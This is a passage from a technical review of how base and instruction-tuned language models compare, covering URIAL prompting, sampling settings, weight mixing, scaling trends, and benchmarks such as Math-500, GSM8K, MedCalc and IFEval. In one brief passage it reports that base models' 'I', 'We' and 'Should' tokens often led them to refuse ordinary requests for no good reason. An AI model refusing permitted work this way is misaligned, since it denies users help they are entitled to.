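The lead of tuned models over base models with URIAL grew from Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B. The tuned model's first-answer score rose by 1.59 points, while the base model's score with URIAL rose by only 0.10. URIAL's early successes may therefore be partly due to the weakness of the tuned models it was compared with.

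Zhao and colleagues also give scores for two of the base models without examples. On the first answer, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.52 and Llama-3.1-8B 6.25, so URIAL closed only about a third of the gap for each. But both models already benefited from URIAL's settings for choosing tokens, which turned out to matter a lot.

### Settings for choosing tokens

A model's output depends on how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

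Lin and colleagues had used temperature 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15 (a value of 1 means no penalty). MT-Bench normally varies the temperature with the topic and applies no penalty. Zhao and colleagues tried different settings on Mistral-7B v0.2. With those used for URIAL, the base model scored 6.61 on the first answer without any examples, compared with 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. (The 6.52 above comes from another run, and GPT-4's marks vary slightly.)

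Changing the sampling settings, especially the temperature, could make the base model much worse. URIAL's scores were nearly constant except at the most random setting, and the tuned model did about equally well at every setting. Tuning therefore seems to make good answers likely enough that some randomness does little harm. A base model's most likely continuation may be a good answer, but the model can still fail to produce it when the program samples less likely tokens.

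The size of the zero-shot gap between base and instruction-tuned models also depends on the sampling temperature, which is separate from the prompt. The gap tends to be larger when both models run at a high temperature than when they always pick the most likely token.

### What the examples contribute

Zhao and colleagues took the URIAL prompt apart. Removing the system text made no clear difference, while adding examples one at a time steadily improved the first answer. They then changed the contents of the three examples and measured the first-answer score again:

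| Contents of the prompt | Mistral-7B, v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each question with another question's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Correct questions and answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The answers alone worked almost as well as the complete examples, so the examples helped mainly by showing the base models what good answers look like, rather than how an answer relates to its question. Pairing questions with the wrong answers made the responses clearly worse, perhaps because the prompt then showed a pattern of answering some other question. Giving questions without answers probably made the models more likely to continue with further questions.

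Zhao and colleagues suspected that URIAL scored poorly on follow-up questions because all of its examples end after one answer. They had GPT-4o write follow-up questions and answers for the examples, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-part examples under a separate heading raised it to 6.71, still about a point below the tuned model's 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues tested larger numbers of single-answer examples, drawn from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality requests and answers. First-answer scores rose with up to about 20 or 30 examples and then levelled off, and Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse with more than 100. Follow-up scores fell as single-answer examples were added, eventually dropping below those of the base model with no examples.

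Choosing examples carefully worked better than using many. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example for URIAL, kept one of the best, then searched for a fifth and a sixth the same way. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fourth example raised the first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, and all three together raised it to 7.81, which is 77% of the way from the bare base model's score to the tuned model's. For Mistral-7B, the best score was 7.52, or 65% of the way.

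These shares are probably too high, because the team picked the examples by their effect on MT-Bench. The team also tested the new prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of 805 requests that a model judge scores by win rate. With all three examples, the win rate rose from 7.3% to 8.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.2% to 8.6% for Mistral-7B. With only one or two of the examples, Mistral-7B's win rate was lower than with plain URIAL.

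### Three rules in place of tuning

Hewitt and colleagues raised a base model's win rate without changing its prompt or its weights. They wrote a small program that adjusts the probability of each possible next token. If x is the text so far and w a possible next token, the combined model uses

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rules give each token a score, and adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by e, or about 2.7. There are three rules:

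1. The longer the response, the higher the score of the token that ends it.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed increase or decrease at every step. The program penalizes the left angle bracket, for example, because the base model tends to copy it from the markers around the request. It also penalizes "I", "We" and "Should", which often led the base model to refuse for no good reason.
3. Any token already used in the response gets a penalty.

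These three rules are the same for every instruction, but when Hewitt and colleagues applied them to Llama-2-7B, its win rate against a tuned version rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%.

The prompt contained only the instruction and its markers, so this result is zero-shot, unlike URIAL's. Some of the usual gap therefore comes from simple faults such as running on, repeating words and copying the markers.

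This result doesn't show that three rules can replace tuning. The combined model still lost about three quarters of its comparisons with a model that Hewitt and colleagues had tuned only lightly, on the 1,030 examples of LIMA, a small set of requests and careful answers. That model was not Meta's own Llama-2 chat model. Hewitt and colleagues thought only one of the three outputs they printed from the combined model was a really good answer, though they hadn't selected those outputs and found many others more reasonable.

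### Training without matched instructions

Hewitt and colleagues also tried forms of training that seem too limited to teach instruction following. In response tuning, they trained the base models on LIMA's answers and left the instructions blank. Llama-2-7B trained this way won 43.3% of its comparisons with the version trained on both instructions and answers, and OLMo-7B won 43.7%.

Fewer than 10% of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the instruction. The result for OLMo-7B hardly changed when the team removed most of this restating. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that answers without questions work well as examples in a prompt.

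The next experiment trained each base model on a single kind of task:

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The percentages are win rates against the version trained on LIMA. A model trained only on poems could give an ordinary answer to a question about how the US states got their names. The training usually left small traces in the answers. The mathematics model, for example, often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, like the solutions in its training data. When a request closely resembled a school mathematics problem, the model answered entirely in the style of those solutions.

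The exception was the model trained on chess games, which wrote almost nothing but chess moves, whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues think this may be partly because games start in so few ways that the first moves become extremely predictable. The chess data had the same markers as the other training data, so the failure shows that training on pairs of inputs and outputs isn't enough to make a model follow instructions.

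Poems and mathematics solutions are poor templates for most answers, so training on them can't have worked just by showing what a good answer looks like. Perhaps many different changes make a base model less likely to continue the request, which leaves a relevant answer among the most probable outputs. The three rules support that explanation but don't prove that the other kinds of training work the same way.

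### Mixing base and tuned weights

Another method uses the numerical weights of a tuned model but applies only part of the change that tuning made. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, calculated

W = W_base + λ(W_tuned − W_base)

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 0.5 gives a point halfway between them. They tried nine values of λ on 18 pairs of models with at least 1 billion parameters, using 21 tasks and 1 to 20 examples per prompt.

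With examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher in nine of the 18 pairs and the tuned model in the other nine. The tuned models averaged 0.3 points lower. Zero-shot scores aren't available for comparison, but the result agrees with FLAN's finding that on tasks with a definite answer, tuning can add little once the prompt includes examples.

In 17 of the 18 pairs, some mixture did better than both the base and the tuned model. The gains over the better of the two were small, and the largest was 2.5 points, for Llama-3-8B. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same tasks they used to report the gains, so some of the smaller gains may be due to luck.

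The best mixtures were worse than the tuned models at open-ended requests. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were lower by 0.9 points (Llama-3.3-70B) to 16.6 points (Llama-2-70B). But for some large models, a different mixture avoided most of this loss. At λ = 0.625, Llama-3-70B scored 4.9% higher (relative) than the fully tuned model on the few-shot tasks, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell by no more than 1%.

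A large model can therefore keep nearly all of its measured ability to answer requests with less than two thirds of the weight change from tuning. Every mixture above λ = 0 includes some of that change, so this isn't evidence that the base model could answer requests as well without tuning.

### Whether tuning only brings out existing ability

Lin and colleagues argue that tuning is largely superficial. Their case is strong for classification, translation and short factual answers, where a few examples often recover nearly the whole gap. It is also fairly strong for the basic habit of answering a request, because Llama-2-7B could not have learned how to explain the rules of kickball or where state names come from through three fixed rules or training on poems.

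Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and tuning more directly by using the same SkillMix examples for both. For Mistral-7B v0.2, putting up to 50 examples in the prompt gave about the same first-answer score as training on them. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best result. A few examples in the prompt therefore seem to have much the same effect as a small amount of tuning.

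Training on more SkillMix examples raised both models' scores on follow-up questions, even though the examples contained only single answers. Putting more of them in the prompt lowered those scores. So tuning taught the models behavior that carried over to a new kind of conversation, while the base models given examples in the prompt mostly copied the format of those examples.

The part of the gap that prompts don't recover is harder to interpret. A base model that succeeds after three examples probably had most of the ability already, but one that fails may either lack the ability or need a better prompt. One extra example raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score by 0.66 points. The share of the gap that prompts close is therefore closer to a minimum for what the base model can do than to a full measure of it, except where the tester chose the prompt using the test itself.

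Still, it seems unlikely that all tuning is superficial. The tuned Llama-3 models far outperform the same base models with URIAL, which could reflect new skills or much more reliable use of old ones. Lin and colleagues write that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that interact with other software. In their results, the open models score well below OpenAI's on coding and mathematics, with or without URIAL.

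Tuning can also make existing knowledge harder to reach. Lin and colleagues asked the base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. The base model, prompted with URIAL, correctly gave the new name, Meta, while the tuned model answered that there had been no change. They cite an earlier experiment in which tuning LLaMA-13B on machine-written instructions lowered its score on the MMLU exam questions from 42.5% to 30.3%.

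## How the accuracy gap changes with model size

Larger models usually have both a higher tuned score, T, and a higher base score, B. The gap between them widens if T rises faster than B and shrinks if B rises faster. It has to shrink as B approaches 100%, because tuning can add at most three points to a base score of 97%.

### FLAN from 422 million to 137 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues used FLAN's method to tune models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They tuned each model on about 40 tasks and held out the same tasks as in their experiment on the number of task clusters. Tuning substantially raised the two largest models' average scores on the held-out tasks but lowered those of the other three. The paper gives the scores by size only in a chart.

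They suggest that capacity may explain this. Learning the 40 tuning tasks may use all of a small model's capacity, which makes it worse at new tasks. A large model also uses some capacity on those tasks, but it learns to follow instructions as well and has enough capacity left to apply that skill to new tasks.

Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it seems doubtful for the 8B model. FLAN's tuning used about 246 million tokens, so that model had more than 30 parameters for every token of tuning data. The 422M model had fewer than two, which makes a shortage more plausible there. (Parameters per token is only a rough guide to how much a model can learn.)

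The training settings may also affect how the gap changes with size. All five models were trained for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. A rate that suits a 137B model may not suit one a few hundred times smaller. The prompts may matter too, if the untuned models received GPT-3's prompts, as in FLAN's main results.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't locate a threshold, because the test included nothing between 8B and 68B.

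### Smaller models that improved

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that T0 improved on held-out tasks even at 3 billion parameters, with the same training mixture as the 11B model. This is the clearest evidence against a general minimum size at which training on a mixture of tasks helps with new ones, though T0 and FLAN differed in too many ways to show why FLAN failed at 8B.

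The evidence from open-ended requests is similar, since people preferred answers from the 1.3B InstructGPT to answers from the 175B GPT-3. The Flan-T5 results from Sun and colleagues include no base models, so we can't use them to extend the comparison to even smaller models.

### Points gained and errors removed

The ratings that Lin and colleagues collected for Llama-2 include a zero-shot comparison at two sizes. If 5, the top rating, counts as perfect, the shortfall is the distance between the base model's rating and 5:

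| Average rating | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, zero-shot | 2.90 | 3.33 |
| Tuned model | 4.47 | 4.67 |
| Gap | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| Share of the shortfall removed | 75% | 80% |

The gap shrank in points as the model grew, but it rose slightly as a share of what the base model got wrong. In the ratings for helpfulness alone, the gap likewise fell from 1.05 to 0.80 points while the share rose from 54% to 62%.

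Such a small disagreement between the two measures suggests that a tenfold increase in size hardly changed what tuning added. Anyone claiming that tuning "helps small models more" needs to specify which measure they mean.

### A task where size mattered and tuning did not

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, at four sizes, on a simple editing task. A program generated sentences containing one to ten offensive words, such as "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot." The prompt listed up to three of those words and specified that the ideal text should remove them and otherwise stay unchanged. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

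OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the models it offered, so these are outside estimates:

| Estimated size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 1.0 ± 0.3% | 1.6 ± 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 1.3B | 1.1 ± 0.3% | 2.5 ± 0.4% | 1.4 |
| 6.7B | 8.7 ± 0.8% | 5.4 ± 0.6% | −3.3 |
| 175B | 38.5 ± 1.3% | 35.6 ± 1.3% | −2.9 |

Accuracy rose by more than 30 points from the smallest model to the largest, with or without tuning. Tuning never changed accuracy by more than 3.3 points, and the base model was more accurate at the two larger sizes. The base model's lead at 175B is within two standard errors of zero, so it may be noise, but there is no sign of a large benefit from tuning.

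This is a rare zero-shot comparison that gives both models the same prompt and has a single correct answer and an unambiguous marking rule. Its weakness is that Scheurer and colleagues wrote the prompt as a passage to continue, ending with the first words of the corrected sentence ("You are"). A base model therefore didn't have to recognize a request or work out how to begin. The hard part was copying a long sentence exactly while leaving out the right words, and the ability to do that seems to depend on model size.

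The same study also had the 175B models summarize 100 Reddit posts, this time with an explicit instruction to write an excellent summary. One of the researchers judged all the summaries, and preferred GPT-3's to the one by the post's own author 19.0 ± 3.9% of the time and InstructGPT's 35.0 ± 4.8% of the time. With only one judge, the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. At the same size, tuning made no clear difference to the editing task but a considerable difference to the summaries, so a trend with size measured on one task might not hold for the other.

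### Eight pairs of models on mathematics

In the widest recent comparison, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight base models and their tuned versions, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They concluded that tuning helps small models substantially, but that its effect on large ones is mixed and often marginal.

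Most of the support for that conclusion comes from Math-500, a set of 500 advanced mathematics problems. A model got 20 attempts at each problem and scored a point if any of them was right. Two programs marked the answers, a standard grader and one called Math-Verify. The first four columns of figures here use the standard grader, and a negative share means that the tuned model made more errors than its base model:

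| Model | Base | Tuned | Gap | Errors removed | Gap with Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 | 12% | 5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 | 86.2 | 14.2 | 51% | 11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | 29.0 | 67.2 | 38.2 | 54% | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | −12.4 | −87% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 | −96% | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | 7.2 | 15% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 5.4 | 53% | 3.4 |
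| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 6% | −0.4 |

The gap in points shrinks with size, most clearly with Math-Verify, where it averages 15.8 points for the three models with up to 3 billion parameters and 1.2 points for the other five. All five of those smaller gaps are within two standard errors of zero. The gap also shrinks within model families, from 5.2 points at 0.6B to −0.8 at 14B for Qwen3, and from 30.6 at 3B to 3.6 at 70B for Llama3.

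But much of the small-model average comes from Llama3-3B, and the smallest model gained little. The trend with size is also less clear when measured by error reduction. With the standard grader, tuning removed about the same share of errors from DeepSeek-V3.1 as from the two 3B models, even though DeepSeek-V3.1 gained far fewer points.

### Two graders, two answers

Changing the grader nearly eliminates the accuracy gap for Qwen3-14B. The base model led the tuned model by 10.8 points under the standard grader but by only 0.8 points under Math-Verify, which gave the tuned model 6.4 points more and the base model 3.6 points less. For Qwen3-8B, the same change turned the base model's 12.4-point lead into an exact tie.

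Both graders compare answers written in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and both make mistakes when answers differ only in form. Munjal and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that Math-Verify had failed to match two ways of writing one quarter that differ only in the size of the fraction on the page. In another case, both graders rejected the answer "C" because the reference answer had it in brackets.

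Scores from the two graders can differ much more than they do on Math-500. Math-Perturb-Hard is a set of 279 problems made by altering existing ones so that a memorized method no longer works. The tuned Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% on it with the standard grader and 68.1% with Math-Verify. Munjal and colleagues take the tuned models' lower scores on these problems as a sign that the gains from tuning are brittle, but they give no base-model scores for the same problems, so base models' scores may have dropped just as much.

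### Why 20 attempts favoured the base models

The base and instruction-tuned models made their 20 attempts differently. For the base models, the program used CoT decoding, which starts one attempt with each of the 20 most likely first tokens of an answer and then always picks the most likely next token. Because each attempt starts with a different token, the solutions can be quite different.

The tuned models instead sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05. Sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, here 20, and rescales the results. If a model gives one token a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, the ratio between them becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and the second token almost never appears. The tuned models' 20 answers must therefore often have been nearly identical.

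This matters a great deal under a rule that counts any success. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

At p = 10%, that comes to 88%. A model that gives the same answer 20 times gains nothing.

The difference could even produce a gap that shrinks with size when the real gap stays constant. Here is an invented case in which all problems are equally hard, the base models' attempts are independent, and the tuned models' attempts are identical:

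| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Base, one attempt | 2% | 10% |
| Tuned, one attempt | 50% | 58% |
| Gap on one attempt | 48 | 48 |
| Base, any of 20 attempts | 33% | 88% |
| Tuned, any of 20 attempts | 50% | 58% |
| Gap on 20 attempts | 17 | −30 |

Tuning helps both model sizes equally when the user asks once, but with 20 attempts it raises the smaller model's score and sharply lowers the larger model's.

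Real attempts fall somewhere between fully independent and identical, so the distortion in the study was probably milder than this. We can't work out how much milder, because Munjal and colleagues don't report single-answer accuracy. They left testing the tuned models with the same sampling method to future work. They said they wanted to see whether tuned models still win when base models have a stronger sampling strategy. That is a reasonable comparison, but it doesn't show how much tuning adds.

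The tuned models' lead at 3B is probably the most credible Math-500 result, since the setup mostly put them at a disadvantage.

### Base models ahead on school mathematics

The study's most striking result comes from GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a request to reason step by step and no solved examples, the base model led in seven of the eight pairs, often by around 30 points. With eight examples in the prompt, most of that lead disappeared:

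| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Gap | Gap with eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | −1.7 | 2.6 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | −14.5 | −3.2 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | −29.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | −30.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | −32.7 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | −26.7 | −1.3 |
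| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | −31.2 | −2.1 |

Munjal and colleagues see this as a sign that tuned models rely on examples in the prompt, while base models can already reason without them.

The tuned models' zero-shot scores seem to be a poor measure of mathematical ability. The tuned Kimi-K2, with about a trillion parameters, scored 67.6% on school mathematics without examples, 17 points below the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which is more than a thousand times smaller. But it solved around 90% of the much harder Math-500 problems, and eight examples in the prompt raised its school mathematics score to 95.8%, so it could surely do school arithmetic before it saw them.

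A more likely explanation is that many correct solutions were lost before grading. The tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format with named fields, and a program repaired malformed output. The base models, whereas, could write freely, and a separate small language model extracted the first final answer from their text. The paper includes no manual check of the GSM8K answers, so the actual cause remains unknown.

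The tuned models' attempts varied little, which must have contributed too, because a single formatting failure would have become 20 failures on the same problem.

If formatting was the main cause, the result is still about how well models follow instructions. It would mean that large tuned models sometimes followed the requested format so badly that the program missed the answer, or that the instruction led them to answer in a form the program wasn't written to handle. It wouldn't mean that tuning had removed a third of Llama3-70B's ability to solve school mathematics problems.

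The results with eight examples are less suspicious but have the same unequal sampling. They show no steady trend with model size. The tuned model was ahead in four pairs, by 1.2 to 7.4 points, and the base model was ahead in the other four, including the three largest.

### Repeated rows in the medical results

Munjal and colleagues also tested the models on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations such as risk scores and dosages. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no examples, six of the eight base models scored higher than their tuned versions. Their largest leads were at 3 billion parameters (33 points for Llama3-3B and 23 for SmolLM-3B), the opposite of the Math-500 pattern.

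Those two leads probably result from a mistake in the table. The base versions of Llama3-3B and SmolLM-3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of the benchmark's seven question categories. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the two models come from different developers. Their overall scores, 62.1% and 61.9%, are also about 10 points higher than the base Llama3-70B's.

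The two scores look even stranger next to the one-example results. Adding a solved example raised every other base model's score by 9 to 20 points but lowered these two by 16 and 17 points.

There are more signs of copying. In the one-example table, the base Qwen3-0.6B's scores match the base Qwen3-8B's zero-shot scores in all seven categories. All eight base models also have the same scores in the tables for direct questions and for questions with the step-by-step request. Perhaps the researchers deliberately ran the base models once and used the results in both tables. If so, at least one of these tables compares the base and tuned versions of each model under different prompts. The choice of table matters a lot, because the step-by-step request raised the tuned Kimi-K2 from 38.0% to 70.1% and cut its base model's lead from 38 points to 6.

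The text states that with one example, every base model except Qwen3-0.6B beat its tuned version, but it cites the zero-shot table, where the exceptions are Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The statement fits the one-example table, though the Qwen3-0.6B exception depends on the row that looks copied.

Without the two doubtful 3B rows, the zero-shot gaps range from −12.3 points (Qwen3-0.6B) to 4.8 (Qwen3-8B), with no consistent trend by size. These results can't establish how the gap changes as models grow, and they are weak evidence that base models are better at clinical calculation.

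### One prediction per question

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, compared base and tuned Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using only the next word each model predicted, without multiple attempts or a grader. The study is about whether models plan for words they haven't written yet, but its two tests also show how much the gap between the same models can vary with the test.

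In one test, the model completes a definition such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". The prompt begins with a solved example, so the test isn't quite zero-shot. Base and tuned models were about equally good when the answer was "a", but base models did slightly better at every size from 1.7B up when it was "an".

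The other test describes a small subtraction, such as one of two cats going away, and the model has to choose whether there now "is" or "are" some number left. All the models did well when the answer was "are". When it was "is", tuned models below 8B mostly failed and those from 8B up were perfect. No base model scored high on these, even at 14B. Tuning therefore made little difference in the smallest models, but a large gap opened at around 8B.

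The base models still wrote the correct number when given the wrong verb, so subtraction wasn't their problem. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to training data, since definitions resemble ordinary text and arithmetic is a focus of instruction tuning. The prompts could also be a cause, because only the tuned models were told to repeat and complete the sentence. However, Hanna and Ameisen report that leaving out the instruction had little effect on the base models' results, which makes this explanation less likely.

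This is the reverse of what the Math-500 results suggest, although both sets of results include Qwen3 models. Tuning can add little when the base model is already capable, as in the completion tasks where FLAN gained almost nothing. But a model may also have to reach a certain size before tuning can bring out an ability. Which happens first will vary by task, so there is no reason to expect the gap to change with size in the same way on every task.

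### A test where neither size nor tuning helped much

On some tests the gap stays small because the base and tuned versions both do badly. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (*Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, 2025) asked models about the US population, for example how likely a person of a given age, sex and income is to have diabetes. They compared the base and tuned versions of five models: Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B, Llama3 8B, Llama3 70B and Gemma3 27B.

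The researchers worked out each model's estimates from the probabilities it gave to lettered answers. They then measured the distance D between those estimates and the survey data, and compared it with the distance for a baseline that knows nothing about the population:

score = 100 × max(1 − D(model) / D(baseline), 0)

A model no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the survey data scores 100.

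On 94 questions that combined two to five personal characteristics, each tuned model scored at least as high as its base model, but the overall change was small and all ten scores were poor. Tuning raised the score above zero on a number of individual questions and lowered it on a smaller number, mainly for DeepSeek and Gemma3. Plečko and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning isn't a key factor for this kind of knowledge.

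Because scores can't fall below zero, they may hide some of the effect of tuning. Suppose the baseline's distance from the data is 0.40. A model whose distance falls from 0.80 to 0.42 after tuning scores 0 both times, even though its estimates are now far better. Another model that goes from 0.42 to 0.36 gains 10 points. Small gaps on a test this hard could therefore hide a real difference between base and tuned models, at both 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

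## Whether larger base models obey checkable constraints

A model can solve a mathematics problem without giving the answer in the requested form. Checkable constraints, such as a word limit, apply to the form of an answer, so they test fairly directly whether a base model follows instructions and whether larger base models follow them more often.

### How IFEval marks an answer

Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval, the most popular test of this kind, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. To write the prompts, they attached one to three constraints to ordinary requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand.

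Under the strict rule, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so a friendly opening line can make a good answer fail. The loose rule also checks versions of the answer with the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, or any combination of these removed. It counts a constraint as met if any version satisfies it.

Each rule produces two scores, the percentage of constraints the model followed and the percentage of prompts on which it followed all of them. One IFEval prompt asks for a description of the Pixel 3A phone in at least 400 words, with double quotation marks around the entire response. Here is how four invented answers would score:

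| Answer | Strict, per constraint | Strict, per prompt | Loose, per constraint | Loose, per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 words in quotation marks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Sure, here it is:" on its own line, then 450 words in quotation marks | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same opening line, then 396 words in quotation marks | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 450 words of forum posts about phones, without quotation marks | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

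The third answer needs its opening line to reach 400 words, but that line falls outside the quotation marks that should enclose the whole answer. It still passes the loose rule because the program tests each constraint separately and can ignore the opening line when it checks the quotation marks.

The scoring method can change a model's result a lot. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, scored 43.1% under the strict rule per prompt and 59.1% under the loose rule per constraint. GPT-4 scored 76.9% and 85.4% on the same two measures.

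### Passing by accident

The forum posts in the last row satisfy the length constraint but ignore the request. Some IFEval prompts have constraints so easy that a base model could meet all of them without addressing the request. One is a question about how to get a satellite timestamp on Android, and the answer must have at least four sentences and use the letter n at least three times. Almost any English paragraph would pass. Another prompt requires the letter q to appear fewer than five times.

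Even typical base-model failures can help a model satisfy checkable constraints. A model that keeps generating text past the point where it should stop will easily reach a minimum length. Some prompts tell the model to repeat the request before answering it, and base models often repeat requests anyway.

Other constraints are very hard to meet by chance, such as answering only in Kannada, putting everything in JSON or ending with an exact phrase. A base model's score therefore depends on the mix of constraints in the test as well as on whether the model used the instruction.

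Suppose that ordinary text would satisfy a fraction f of the prompts by accident. If a model obeys the instruction on some prompts and otherwise passes at this rate, its score s implies that it obeyed on

(s − f) / (1 − f)

of them. With an invented f of 20%, a base score of 23% would mean about 4% real obedience, and a tuned score of 82% would mean about 78%. The raw gap of 59 points would understate the difference in obedience, which would be about 74 points.

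Researchers could estimate f by removing the constraints from the prompts and checking how often the base model's responses still satisfy them. Without this control, a score of 20% or 30% is weak evidence that a base model used the instructions at all.

### Scores by size and family

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tested base and tuned models on IFEval for its Open LLM Leaderboard. The tests were zero-shot, and Hugging Face scored them by strict accuracy, both per prompt and per constraint. The Yi models, from the Chinese developer 01.AI, allow a comparison across sizes within one family.

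The leaderboard combines these into one number, apparently their average. The two parts can be recovered if the 541 prompts contain 834 constraints, a total that fits the percentages Zhou and colleagues published. For instance, the base Yi-1.5-34B's score of 28.41% corresponds to 118 prompts and 292 constraints satisfied. All ten Yi scores used here split into whole numbers this way.

Three newer pairs come from Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*. That study introduces REDIPO, a method for making tuned models' answers more varied, and it tested the original base and tuned models for comparison. All scores in this table are strict and per prompt, with the Yi figures calculated from the leaderboard:

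| Model | Year | Base | Tuned | Gap | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2023 | 22.7 | 28.1 | 5.4 | Tuned model only |
| Yi-34B | 2023 | 24.6 | 41.2 | 16.6 | Tuned model only |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 2024 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 23.5 | Tuned model only |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2024 | 23.1 | 55.1 | 32.0 | Tuned model only |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2024 | 21.8 | 55.3 | 33.5 | Tuned model only |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 8.9 | 74.3 | 65.4 | Not specified |
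| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 34.9 | 81.7 | 46.8 | Not specified |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2025 | 22.9 | 82.3 | 59.4 | Not specified |

The Yi base models did not get better at meeting constraints on form as they grew. Their five scores lie within 3 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 1.8 points. They did improve on other tests, so they evidently gained knowledge with size. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, rose from 31% for the base Yi-1.5-6B to 47% for the 34B model.

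The gap between base and tuned models widened with size in both generations of Yi because only the tuned models improved. Among the Yi-1.5 models, nearly all of the increase came between 6B and 9B. Munjal and colleagues found the opposite trend on Math-500, where the gap shrank and base models often did well.

For tuned models, a newer generation made at least as much difference as a larger size. At 6 billion parameters, the tuned score rose by 17 points from Yi to Yi-1.5, while the base score stayed about the same. Going from 6B to 34B added 13 points to the tuned score for Yi and 10 for Yi-1.5.

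The trend within Yi doesn't hold across families. The smallest model in the table, Qwen3-4B, has the highest base score, and Llama-3.1-8B has by far the lowest. Samuel and colleagues tested only one size from each family, so these differences could come from training data, test settings or both, and they aren't evidence of an effect of size.

Qwen2-72B, a much larger base model, may score higher, at about 38%. That figure seems to come from a Hugging Face discussion, where a user quotes 38.24% and a reply explains that the model is a base model. Neither post gives the metric or the prompt format. The figure can't be the share of the 541 prompts that the model followed, because 206 prompts would be 38.08% and 207 would be 38.26%. It may be the leaderboard's average, on which the Yi base models in the table scored between 26% and 30%.

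Even so, the models compared would come from different families. If the gap between Qwen2-72B's two strict scores were about the same as for most of these Yi models, it would score around 32% per prompt, slightly below Qwen3-4B. Qwen2-72B's lead over Yi is therefore weak evidence that larger base models obey constraints better.

### Low scores with other causes

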